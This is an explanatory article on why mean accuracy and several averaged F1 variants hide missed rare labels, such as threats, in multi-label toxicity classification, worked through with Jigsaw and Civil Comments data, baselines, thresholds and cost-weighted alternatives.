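# Why mean accuracy misleads in multi-label toxicity classification, and which metrics show whether rare harmful labels are caught

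## The task, the comments and the four counts

Toxicity classification is the automatic labelling of online comments by the kinds of abuse they contain. The New York Times uses one such tool to help its human reviewers, according to Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds software for online discussion. A comment may contain more than one kind of abuse, since a threat can also be insulting and obscene. Multi-label classification therefore gives each comment a separate yes or no for every label, so none, one or several labels can apply.

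Multi-class classification, the older and more common set-up, puts each comment in exactly one class. Van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, ran the same kinds of classifier on multi-class and multi-label data. Their multi-class data were 24,783 tweets, each classed as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. A multi-class classifier picks the class with the highest score. In multi-label classification, a comment can score high on every label or on none, so someone has to set a threshold for each label.

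Mean accuracy, a common metric for multi-label classifiers, is the share of correct yes-or-no decisions for each label, averaged over the labels. Most comments have none of the labels, so a classifier can get a nearly perfect score without detecting a single threat. The rarer the labels are, the closer to perfect that score can be.

### The Wikipedia comments

Much of the research uses a dataset that Jigsaw released in December 2017 for the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The comments come from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and one another. Jigsaw also runs Perspective, a service that scores comments for toxicity. Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

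About 5,000 crowd workers rated the comments using six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A "yes" means that most of a comment's raters chose that label, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. The majority is not always right, and later re-labelling studies dispute some of these labels, but nearly every score on this dataset treats them as the correct answers.

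Papers use two sizes of the dataset. The smaller is the training set, which has 159,571 comments. The larger has 223,549, because it adds the 63,978 test comments that counted towards the contest scores, whose labels Jigsaw published after the contest. Van Aken and colleagues used the full set, but *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) describes splitting only the training comments as the usual practice. The choice changes the label counts considerably. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults* (2021) gives 478 threats for the training set, while the full set has 689.

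The counts below come from van Aken and colleagues and cover the full set of 223,549 comments. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) has the same six label counts. Dividing a label's count by 223,549 gives its prevalence, the share of comments that truly carry it.

| Label | Comments | Prevalence | About one comment in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 21,384 | 9.57% | 10 |
| Obscene | 12,140 | 5.43% | 18 |
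| Insult | 11,304 | 5.06% | 20 |
| Identity hate | 2,117 | 0.95% | 106 |
| Severe toxic | 1,962 | 0.88% | 114 |
| Threat | 689 | 0.31% | 324 |
| No label | 201,081 | 89.95% | 1.1 |

Insult, the third most common label in the table, is more than five times as common as identity hate. From here on, a "rare label" is one that about 1% of comments or fewer carry. In this dataset, the rare labels are identity hate, severe toxic and threat.

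Only 22,468 comments have any label, and together they have 49,596 labels, or about 2.2 each. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) treats obscene, threat, insult and identity hate as sub-labels of toxic and severe toxic. The data roughly fit this structure, but 1,084 comments have some other label without having "toxic".

Forcing comments with several labels into single classes shrinks the counts for rare labels. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018) reports class shares for the training set that add up to 100%, so each comment counts only once. This leaves 163 threats instead of 478, and only 41 severe toxic comments. The other two thirds of the threats are still in the data, but under other classes.

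Merging all six labels into one "abusive" class also hides the threats. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* did this by counting a comment as positive if it had any label. Threats make up about 3% of that class, so a classifier could miss all 689 of them and still catch about 97% of the abusive comments.

Van Aken and colleagues note that Jigsaw published no official definitions of the six labels, so it is not entirely clear what the raters had in mind. Jigsaw did describe a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. *Hate, Obscenity, and Insults*, which studied the comments that children see on YouTube, had to label its own comments and wrote definitions to do so. Under those definitions, a comment is obscene if it is sexually offensive or uses socially offensive words, an insult if that language targets someone, and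 identity hate if it uses a stereotype about race, colour or ethnicity against a group. A threat does not have to contain offensive language.

The prevalences also depend on how the comments were picked. For *Ex Machina*, the paper TensorFlow cites for this dataset, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected talk-page comments to study personal attacks. They began with a random sample of 37,611 comments, but only 0.9% were attacks, which was too few to train on. They then added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking the five comments around each block. Attacks made up 16.9% of the added comments and 11.7% of the combined set.

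*Wikipedia Talk Labels*, the original release of the toxicity ratings, refers readers to a research paper for its collection method. If that method produced the same mixture of comments, as seems likely, the 10% toxic rate is well above what a moderator would see on ordinary talk pages, and threats there may be much rarer than one comment in 324.

### From a score to a decision

For each label, a classifier gives a comment a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the comment if the score is above a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of an online course, uses the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 flags both, and a threshold of 0.95 flags only the first. The course warns against defaulting to 0.5 when one class is much rarer than the other or when one kind of mistake is more serious. Both conditions hold for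 threats. Each of the six labels can have its own threshold, and van Aken and colleagues searched for a suitable one for each.

Once the threshold is fixed, every comment falls into one of four groups for a given label. Suppose that 10,000 comments include 30 threats, about the prevalence in the Jigsaw data, and that a classifier flags 40 comments as threats and is right about 20 of them. (The numbers are invented.)

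| | Truly a threat | Not a threat | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 20 true positives (TP) | 20 false positives (FP) | 40 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,950 true negatives (TN) | 9,960 |
| Total | 30 | 9,970 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a miss. The same Google course defines four standard metrics that are calculated from this table.

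| Metric | Meaning | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | (TP + TN) / all comments | 9,970 / 10,000 = 99.7% |
| Precision | Of the flagged comments, the share that are threats | TP / (TP + FP) | 20 / 40 = 50% |
| Recall | Of the threats, the share with a flag | TP / (TP + FN) | 20 / 30 = 67% |
| False positive rate | Of the comments that are not threats, the share with a flag | FP / (FP + TN) | 20 / 9,970 = 0.2% |

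This classifier misses a third of the threats, and half of the comments it flags are not threats. Its accuracy is still 99.7%, the same as the always-no baseline, a classifier that never assigns any label, would get on these comments. Accuracy is high because most of the comments are true negatives, 9,950 in all, and it counts each one as correct. They also keep the false positive rate very low, because they are in its denominator. Precision and recall are calculated without true negatives.

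All four metrics depend on the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold makes the same classifier flag 200 comments, 27 of them threats. Recall rises to 90%, but precision drops to 13.5%, so a moderator now reads about seven comments for each threat found. The false positive rate rises too, but is still only 1.7%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

Wulczyn and colleagues wanted to estimate how common personal attacks were on Wikipedia, so they set their classifier's threshold where misses and false alarms were roughly equal in number. At that threshold, 0.425, precision and recall were both 0.63 and the false positive rate was 0.0034. At the 0.9% prevalence of their random sample, 10,000 comments would contain about 90 attacks. The classifier would find 57 of them, miss 33, and raise 34 false alarms. Its 91 flags would be close to the true number of attacks, which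 is what they needed for their estimate. A moderator trying to find the attacks would probably accept more false alarms to catch some of the 33 missed.

Recall on a rare label is measured on very few comments. The contest's scored test set contains 211 threats (the full 689 minus the 478 in the training set), so each one found or missed moves recall by about half a percentage point, which is tolerable. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, however, tests on 1,500 comments from a split of the training set. At the training set's prevalence, a sample of that size would contain four or five threats, and a single one would move recall by 20 points or more. Google's course similarly calls recall less meaningful when there are only one or two positives. Recall for threats should therefore appear alongside the number of threats in the test set.

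### Civil Comments

The other common dataset, Civil Comments, is about nine times as large. It comes from a commenting plugin of the same name that ran on about 50 English-language news sites. When the plugin shut down in 2017, it left its public comments from 2015 to 2017 as an open archive, and Jigsaw had crowd workers rate them. The version in the TensorFlow catalogue has 1,999,514 comments and seven labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) introduced the data in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* and reported that 8.00% of the 1.8 million comments they had then were toxic.

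Each label in this dataset is a fraction of raters, so a value of 0.4 for threat means that four raters in ten saw a threat. For its contest on this dataset, Jigsaw counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity value was 0.5 or above, according to Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* applied the same rule to the other labels. Under that rule, a comment with a threat value of 0.4 is not a threat, and a classifier that flags it as one has produced a false positive. A label's prevalence therefore depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses, and a higher threshold makes rare labels rarer.

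### Why a missed threat matters more

Accuracy counts a missed threat and a missed obscenity as one error each, though they affect the recipient very differently. Someone may swear as a joke or at their own mistake, and missing such a comment may do no harm. Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred*, a description of the Wikipedia dataset, warns that these comments are likely to count as toxic anyway.

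Wulczyn and colleagues cite a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 54% of people who had experienced online harassment said they took part less in the project where it happened. They also cite research that connects online hate speech and cyberbullying with physical violence and suicide. This evidence doesn't separate threats from other abuse, but the threat label most directly concerns someone's safety.

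*Which one is more toxic?* (2022) combined the six labels into a single severity score, giving severe toxic a weight of 12, identity hate 9, threat 8, insult 6, obscene 5 and toxic 4. These weights are the contest team's own choice and do not measure harm, but the three rare labels have the highest weights and the most common label has the lowest. Mean accuracy gives all six labels the same weight, and within each label it counts a miss the same as a false alarm. Google recommends recall when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Recall is a reasonable starting point for threats, provided that precision stays high enough for moderators to keep up with the flags.

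## What arithmetic shows about accuracy when most comments carry no label

Recall on a rare label does count towards accuracy, but only a little. To see how little, take N comments, of which P truly carry the label. The classifier gets TP of those P comments right, so its recall is TP / P. It gets TN of the other N − P comments right, and TN / (N − P) is 1 minus its false positive rate. Splitting accuracy into these two parts gives

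accuracy = (TP + TN) / N = (P / N) × (TP / P) + ((N − P) / N) × (TN / (N − P))

and, since P / N is the prevalence,

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate).

*Predicting Extubation Readiness in Extreme Preterm Infants based on Patterns of Breathing* (2018), a study of when premature babies can come off a ventilator, derives the same formula in medical terms, with sensitivity in place of recall and specificity in place of 1 minus the false positive rate.

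Threats make up 0.31% of comments, so recall has a weight of 0.31% in accuracy and the false positive rate accounts for the other 99.69%. A classifier that went from finding no threats to finding all of them, with no change in its false positive rate, would gain 0.31 percentage points of accuracy. It would gain just as much by cutting its false positive rate from 0.31% to zero. Recall has about 31 times as much weight for the toxic label as it does for threats.

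### The always-no baseline

The always-no baseline flags nothing, so its recall and false positive rate are both zero, and its accuracy on a label is 1 minus that label's prevalence. The table gives this accuracy for the 223,549 Jigsaw comments, using the label counts from van Aken and colleagues. The last column is for an invented "half-blind" model, which makes no mistakes on the three common labels and never flags a rare one.

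| Label | Always-no accuracy | Half-blind model's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 90.43% | 100% |
| Obscene | 94.57% | 100% |
| Insult | 94.94% | 100% |
| Identity hate | 99.05% | 99.05% |
| Severe toxic | 99.12% | 99.12% |
| Threat | 99.69% | 99.69% |
| Mean | 96.30% | 99.64% |

With six decisions for each comment, there are 1,341,294 decisions in all, and the baseline gets 49,596 of them wrong.

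The half-blind model gets only 4,768 decisions wrong, one for each rare label it misses. A reader who saw only its mean accuracy of 99.64% could not tell that it had missed every threat and every case of identity hate. Its macro-averaged F1 would be only 0.5. A model that missed every threat but made no other errors would have an even higher mean accuracy, 99.95%.

### Imbalance and averaging

These scores are high for two reasons. Threats are so rare that missing all of them lowers accuracy on the threat label by only 0.31 percentage points. Averaging over six labels then divides that loss by six, to 0.05 points.

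Suppose the threat label were balanced, with half of all comments being threats. A model that missed every threat would have 50% accuracy on that label and, if it were perfect on the other five, a mean accuracy of 91.7%. Averaging therefore makes the drop in accuracy 6 times smaller. The rarity of threats in the real dataset makes it about 160 times smaller again, so most of the problem here is imbalance.

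Reporting accuracy for each label removes the averaging, but the figure for threats is still 99.69%. Averaging recall instead of accuracy removes the effect of the imbalance, and the half-blind model's score drops to 50%. That is low enough to reveal a problem, but it doesn't show which labels failed. A model that missed every threat and nothing else would have a mean recall of 83%, and so would one that missed a sixth of the comments under every label. Only reporting recall for each label would distinguish the two models.

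### Why a useful detector can lose to doing nothing

In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, a classifier with 50% precision had exactly the same accuracy as the always-no baseline. This was no coincidence. The baseline is right about every comment without the label, and there are FP + TN of those. The classifier is right about TP + TN comments. The difference between their accuracies is therefore

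(TP + TN) / N − (FP + TN) / N = (TP − FP) / N.

This is positive only if true positives outnumber false positives. So a classifier beats the baseline on accuracy if its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is above one half, and loses if it is below. Recall affects the size of the gap but not which of the two is more accurate.

A threat detector with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.4 would flag 1,550 of the Jigsaw comments, of which 620 would be threats. A moderator would find a threat in about two of every five flagged comments, compared with one in 324 comments read at random. But the detector would make 999 errors (930 false alarms and 69 misses), while the baseline, which flags nothing, makes only 689. The detector's accuracy would be 99.55%, lower than the baseline's 99.69%.

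Suppose a developer has a model that is perfect on the other five labels but never flags threats. Adding this detector also lowers mean accuracy, from 99.95% to 99.93%, so a developer who picks the version with the higher mean will throw the threat detector away.

This is the accuracy paradox, in which a model with no predictive power can be more accurate than a model with some. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), which forecast irregular changes of national leaders month by month, gives a real example. Its predictions were 98.8% accurate, while predicting "no change" every time was 99.8% accurate. By the formula above, false alarms must have outnumbered correct ones by about 1% of all country-months. Since only about 0.2% of country-months had such a change, at most about one alarm in seven was right. Such forecasts may still be useful if someone can check each alarm easily.

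The one-half rule also applies to single comments, so flagging a comment raises expected accuracy only if it is more likely than not to be a threat. Suppose 100 comments each have a 30% chance of being a threat. A classifier tuned for accuracy leaves them all unflagged and misses about 30 threats. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) reports that learning algorithms that maximise accuracy favour the majority class and, on very unbalanced data, rarely predict the minority class. In all 26 cases it examined, the error rate was higher for minority-class examples than for majority-class ones.

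Accuracy can even rise as a detector becomes less useful. Suppose one in 3,000 comments on ordinary talk pages is a threat, and the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same. Its precision falls from 40% to about 7%, because there are fewer threats to find and about as many harmless comments to flag by mistake. But its accuracy rises slightly, from 99.55% to 99.58%.

### Hamming loss, exact match and software defaults

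Papers on multi-label classification often report Hamming loss, the share of yes-or-no decisions that are wrong. The R package mldr (2020) computes it in one line of code that averages the mismatches between true and predicted labels. Hamming loss is 1 minus mean accuracy, so it has the same problems. On the Jigsaw data, the baseline's Hamming loss is 0.037 and the half-blind model's is 0.0036, and both look impressively low.

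Averaging the labels' accuracies (macro-averaging) gives the same result as pooling all the decisions first (micro-averaging), because every label has the same number of comments. For precision, recall and F1, the two methods can give different results.

An example in the manual page for *sklearn.metrics.hamming_loss*, from the Python library scikit-learn, scores a prediction of "no" for every label. It uses two items with two labels each, and three of the four true answers are "yes", so the loss is 0.75. Always predicting "no" does badly on that data because it scores well only when nearly all the true answers are "no".

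Exact-match accuracy, also called subset accuracy, is stricter because it counts a comment as correct only if all six decisions about it are right. The always-no baseline scores 89.95%, the share of comments with no label. Its exact-match error rate is therefore 10.05%, compared with a Hamming loss of 3.70%.

Exact-match accuracy counts a comment as correct only if every label is right, but this stricter rule doesn't help much with rare labels. The model that misses every rare label fails on any comment that has one. There are between 2,117 such comments (the number with identity hate) and 4,768, depending on how much the labels overlap, so the model's exact-match accuracy is between 97.9% and 99.1%. A model that misses only the threats gets 99.69%. Exact match also gives a model no credit for catching a threat if it misses an insult in the same comment.

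Software libraries use the word "accuracy" for several of these metrics. In Lightning AI's *Accuracy*, the manual page for a set of metrics used with PyTorch models, the multi-label version computes mean accuracy by default, averaging over labels with a threshold of 0.5. A user has to turn the averaging off to get a figure for each label. Scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.accuracy_score* uses exact match for multi-label data, and PyTorch's *torcheval.metrics.MultilabelAccuracy* does so by default, with the Hamming version as an option. With default settings, the always-no baseline would therefore score 96.30% with Lightning AI's function and 89.95% with the other two.

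Keras, a library for building neural networks, is less predictable. When a user asks for "accuracy", the library picks a metric based on the shape of the data, according to Keras' *Model training APIs*. One of the candidates, binary accuracy, is mean accuracy. TensorFlow's code for it rounds each score to 0 or 1 and averages the correct decisions over the labels. But if the model has one output per label, Keras picks categorical accuracy, which is meant for multi-class data. Keras' *Accuracy metrics* defines it as how often the predictions match labels with a single correct class. The metric checks whether the label with the highest score is also the label with the highest value in the data, without using a threshold.

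That comparison makes little sense for a comment with no label, because all six values are zero. If ties go to the first label in the list, and that label is toxic, then a model that always gives toxic its highest score is counted as correct on every unlabelled comment and every toxic one, regardless of how it handles threats. Those comments make up 99.5% of the Jigsaw data.

This kind of mismatch confused someone on a Google developer forum. In the thread *Accuracy metrics in multi-class multi-label classification*, they got an accuracy of 0.336 from Keras and 0.989 from scikit-learn for the same five-label model, because the metrics were different. A paper that reports "accuracy" on multi-label data should say which metric it used.

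### When accuracy is a sound choice

Accuracy is a sensible metric when a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows this using expected cost, the average cost of a classifier's decisions when each kind of error is assigned its own cost. If every error costs 1 and every correct decision costs 0, expected cost is the error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus that. On those terms, the threat detector above is worse than doing nothing, since it causes 999 units of harm instead of 689. Most people would dispute the assumption that wrongly flagging a harmless comment is as bad as missing a threat.

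Suppose instead that a missed threat counts c times as much as a false alarm. Each threat found then removes c from the total error, and each false alarm adds 1, so a detector beats the baseline when c × TP is larger than FP. This means its precision must exceed 1 / (1 + c) instead of one half.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Precision needed to beat doing nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
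| 10 | 9.1% |
| 30 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

The detector with a precision of 0.4 is worth using if a missed threat is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. For comparison, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) rates a missed syphilis case as 10 to 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, and uses 30 as a working figure. These figures don't show how harmful a missed threat is on a website, and Ferrer advises setting such weights with experts in the task.

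A classifier can also beat the baseline without using the best threshold. In the earlier 10,000-comment example, lowering the threshold caught seven more threats and raised 153 more false alarms. Both thresholds beat the baseline if a missed threat is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but the lower one is the better choice only if a missed threat is at least 22 times as bad.

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) adjusts accuracy for how serious each kind of error is. Its weighted accuracy gives one weight to comments with the label and another to comments without it, and equals ordinary accuracy when the two weights are the same. When comments with the label weigh 30 times as much, the threat detector scores 98.8% and the always-no baseline scores 91.5%. The detector now ranks above the baseline, as it should, but 91.5% is still a misleadingly high score for a classifier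 that catches no threats.

*A study on cost behaviors of binary classification measures in class-imbalanced problems* (2014) criticizes accuracy more harshly, calling it "improper" for unbalanced data because it gives a miss the same weight however rare the class becomes. This objection seems too broad. A threat does not become more harmful because fewer people make threats, and for some rare classes a miss may be no worse than a false alarm. The better objection is that accuracy gives far too little weight to missed threats in particular.

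Accuracy is also more informative when reported next to the baseline. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a 97% accuracy that seems perfectly good until one learns that always choosing the majority class would get 99%. The paper mentions published methods with this fault.

In *Accuracy metric for multi-label classification*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, a user reported a mean accuracy of 0.9643 for a model that assigns photographs labels from a set of 20. Setting all its predictions to zero gave 0.9224. The model therefore removed a little over half of the errors of that all-zero baseline, which is real progress but much less than "96% accurate" suggests. The user's second model, for other data, had an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 but left most images without any label.

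Ferrer divides a classifier's expected cost by that of the best system that always gives the same answer. A ratio above 1 means the classifier does worse than that system, which ignores the comments. The threat detector's ratio is 1.45 when misses and false alarms are weighted equally, and 0.15 when a miss is weighted 30 times as heavily as a false alarm.

The comparison has to be made one label at a time, though. Averaged over the six labels, the half-blind model makes 4,768 errors to the baseline's 49,596, a ratio of 0.10, which looks excellent. But on threats alone it makes exactly as many errors as the baseline, a ratio of 1.

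### Balanced accuracy

The obvious fix is to change the weights in the formula, as balanced accuracy does. It averages recall and 1 minus the false positive rate, so each has a weight of one half whatever the label's prevalence. The always-no baseline gets 50% on every label, which is clearly a poor score. The half-blind model's average over the six labels falls from 99.64% to 75%.

A model that misses every threat but is otherwise perfect still gets a mean balanced accuracy of 91.7%, so the averaging problem remains. Reporting balanced accuracy for each label would fix that, but the metric has a more serious problem with false alarms.

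Ferrer shows that balanced accuracy also has built-in weights, with each error weighted by the inverse of how common its true class is. In the Jigsaw data, a missed threat therefore counts as much as 323 false alarms, and a missed toxic comment as much as 9.5. These weights depend on how the comments were collected and have nothing to do with harm. If the dataset had half as many threats, the weight of missing one would roughly double.

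Because missing a rare label lowers balanced accuracy much more than a false alarm does, a detector can raise many false alarms and still score well. We can compare the earlier threat detector with a looser one that has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 5%.

| | Original detector | Looser detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats found, out of 689 | 620 | 655 |
| False alarms | 930 | 11,143 |
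| Precision | 40% | 5.6% |
| Accuracy | 99.55% | 95.00% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.8% | 95.0% |

The looser detector scores slightly higher on balanced accuracy. It finds 35 more threats, but moderators have to read over 10,000 more comments, which raises the number they read per threat found from 2.5 to about 18. Some sites might accept that if a missed threat is serious enough and they have the staff, but they can't see the tradeoff from balanced accuracy alone.

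Researchers in medical imaging have found the same problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for detecting early oesophageal cancer, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a system's usefulness, because even a low false positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms when disease is rare. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) notes that balanced accuracy does not respond to changes in precision and cannot weight one kind of error more heavily than another.

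*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing metrics for image analysis, recommends balanced accuracy when each class should contribute equally, and expected cost when the evaluator wants to set the prevalence explicitly. Expected cost suits threats better because a site can enter its own prevalence and penalty for a missed threat. Without an agreed penalty, a site can still report recall and precision for threats side by side and let readers judge the trade-off.

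## What precision, recall and F1 show, and what averaging them hides

Precision and recall for threats are two numbers, and a developer who has to pick one classifier out of several usually wants a single one. The usual choice is F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. On the Jigsaw data, a classifier that flags every comment as a threat has a recall of 100% and a precision of 0.31%. The ordinary average of these is about 50%, but F1 is 0.6%.

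Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write F1 in terms of counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Neither precision nor recall uses true negatives, so F1 doesn't either. In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, with 20 true positives, 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, F1 is 40 / 70, or 0.57. Adding a million harmless comments, all correctly left unflagged, would raise accuracy from 99.7% to 99.997% but leave F1 at 0.57. The always-no baseline has no true positives, so its F1 is 0.

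F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. F-beta lets the evaluator change that. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2022), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, give it as

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

Setting β = 1 gives F1, which weights misses and false alarms equally. People who report F1 often make this choice without noticing. With β = 2 (F2), a miss adds four times as much to the denominator as a false alarm. In the 10,000-comment example, lowering the threshold caught 27 threats instead of 20 but raised 173 false alarms instead of 20. F1 falls from 0.57 to 0.23 and F2 from 0.63 to 0.42, so the higher threshold scores better on both. The lower threshold scores better only if β is above about 3.7.

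### Averaging over labels

Six labels have six F1 scores, and there are four common ways to turn them into one.

- Macro-averaging takes the plain mean of the six scores.
- Micro-averaging adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all the labels and computes one F1 from the totals.
- Weighted averaging takes a mean of the six scores in which each label's weight is the number of comments that carry it.
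- Per-comment averaging computes an F1 over the six decisions about each comment, then takes the mean over comments.

The half-blind model from the last section is perfect on the three common labels and never flags a rare one. It has 44,828 true positives, no false positives and 4,768 false negatives, so its micro-F1 is 89,656 / 94,424, or 0.95. The table compares it with a model that misses only the threats and with one whose precision and recall are 0.5 on every label.

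| | Misses all three rare labels | Misses only threats | Half right on every label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micro-F1 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| F1 for threats alone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Toxic, obscene and insult account for 90% of all the labels in the data and threats for 1.4%, so performance on threats barely affects micro-F1. A model that finds every instance of those three common labels and none of the others, with no false positives, still scores 0.95. Lipton and colleagues show algebraically that micro-averaging obscures performance on rare labels. *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011) also notes that a model can do very poorly on infrequent labels and still have a reasonably good micro-F1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) recommends micro-averaging for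 imbalanced data on the grounds that it emphasises rare classes, but micro-averaging gives more weight to common ones.

Macro-F1 gives a clearer warning, since a score of 0.50 would make most readers suspicious. But a model that misses half the labels entirely, including threat, can have the same macro-F1 as one that is half right on every label. Of these reports, only a table of precision, recall and F1 for each label shows which labels the model missed.

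Macro-averaging gives each label's F1 equal weight, but the scores have different baselines. Flagging every comment gives an F1 of 0.17 for toxic and 0.006 for threats, so an F1 of 0.4 is a much better result for threats than for toxic. The threat score also has more room to improve, and Lipton and colleagues conclude that macro-F1 arguably gives rare labels more than an equal share of the weight.

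Per-comment F1 is often undefined on this data. About 90% of comments have no label, and when the classifier correctly flags nothing, F1 for that comment is 0 / 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, suggest setting F1 to 1 when there are only true negatives. The half-blind model then scores at least 0.978, because at most 4,768 of the 223,549 comments have a rare label. If the software uses 0, even a perfect classifier scores 0.10. A per-comment F1 is hard to interpret unless the paper reports which value it used.

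*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that micro-F1 equals accuracy in multi-class tasks, where every wrong answer is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another. The equality fails in multi-label classification, where a missed threat is only a false negative. On the Jigsaw data, the baseline that answers no to every label has a mean accuracy of 96.3% and a micro-F1 of 0.

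*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 32,460 conversations for testing guardrails, the models that screen conversations with chatbots. Each unsafe conversation is labelled with one or more of 15 categories. Without training on these categories, LlamaGuard3-8B told safe from unsafe with 70.0% accuracy, but its micro-F1 over the categories, computed on unsafe conversations only, was 13.8%, and its macro-F1 was 3.9%. ShieldGemma-2B was slightly less accurate, at 68.1%, but had a macro-F1 of 39.9%. Some of LlamaGuard's low score probably comes from having to use categories it was not built for, since training on the benchmark raised its macro-F1 to 68.8%. Even so, anyone choosing between the two untrained models by accuracy would have picked LlamaGuard, which was far worse at identifying the kind of harm.

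### Several metrics called "macro-F1"

Macro-F1 as described above is the mean of the labels' F1 scores. Some researchers instead average precision and recall over the labels and compute one F1 from the two means. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found both formulas in use under the same name.

Suppose one label has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, and another has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1. Each has an F1 of 0.18, so the mean of the F1 scores is 0.18. Mean precision and mean recall are both 0.55, so the F1 of the means is 0.55. The first label's high precision offsets the second's low precision in the mean, although neither label has a usable classifier.

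Opitz and Burst prove that the F1 of the means, computed from mean precision and mean recall, is never lower than the mean of the labels' F1 scores, and that the gap can approach 0.5. By their formula, the two are equal only if the ratio of precision to recall is the same for every label. That ratio may well vary in toxicity classifiers, because a single threshold for all labels can lead them to flag rare labels sparingly and common labels freely. If the three rare labels each have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.2, and the three common labels each have a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9, the mean of the F1 scores is 0.52 and the F1 of the means is 0.62.

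The choice between the mean of the F1 scores and the F1 of the means can also change which classifier ranks first. Opitz and Burst give an example in which a bias towards one class raises a classifier's score under one formula and lowers it under the other. They recommend the mean of the F1 scores. Confusing the two has practical consequences. Opitz quotes a team in a 2023 competition that trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers used the F1 of the means.

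"Macro" can also mean an average over something other than labels. A classification report for one label often has a row for "yes" and a row for "no", each with its own F1, and a macro average of the two. For the always-no baseline on threats, F1 is 0 for "yes" and 0.998 for "no", so the macro average is 0.50 even though the classifier finds no threats. Researchers might instead merge the six labels and average over two classes, toxic and non-toxic. The half-blind model's "macro-F1" differs greatly depending on which average is used.

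| What the average covers | Half-blind model's "macro-F1" |
| --- | --- |
| The six labels | 0.50 |
| "Yes" and "no" for each label, then the six labels | 0.75 |
| The merged classes toxic and non-toxic | at least 0.98 |

The last figure is so high because most comments with a rare label also have a common one, which the model flags. It leaves a comment entirely unflagged only if all the comment's labels are rare. At most 1,084 comments have only rare labels, since 1,084 have some label but not "toxic".

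The weighted average in a two-class report is even less informative. For recall, it multiplies each class's recall by that class's share of the comments, then adds the results. Recall for "no" is 1 minus the false positive rate, so this is the same formula as the one for accuracy in the last section. Powers (2015) makes the same point in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*. For the always-no baseline on threats, which never flags a comment, the last line of the report shows weighted precision, recall and F1 that round to 0.99, 1.00 and 1.00.

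### Choosing a threshold

All these metrics depend on the threshold. Many tools use 0.5 by default, which is often too high for a rare label. A classifier's scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the comments with a threat score of 0.3 really are threats. With calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.5 gives the best possible accuracy but can miss many threats, as the last section showed.

*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (Sumpter, 2023) shows how harmless comments can make this worse. Using artificial data and logistic regression, a simple classifier, Sumpter found that enlarging the negative class lowered the classifier's scores while the threshold stayed at 0.5. In *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), the best F1 on a highly imbalanced artificial dataset was 58.0% without threshold tuning. With tuning, two methods reached 67.5%, the highest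 F1 possible on that data.

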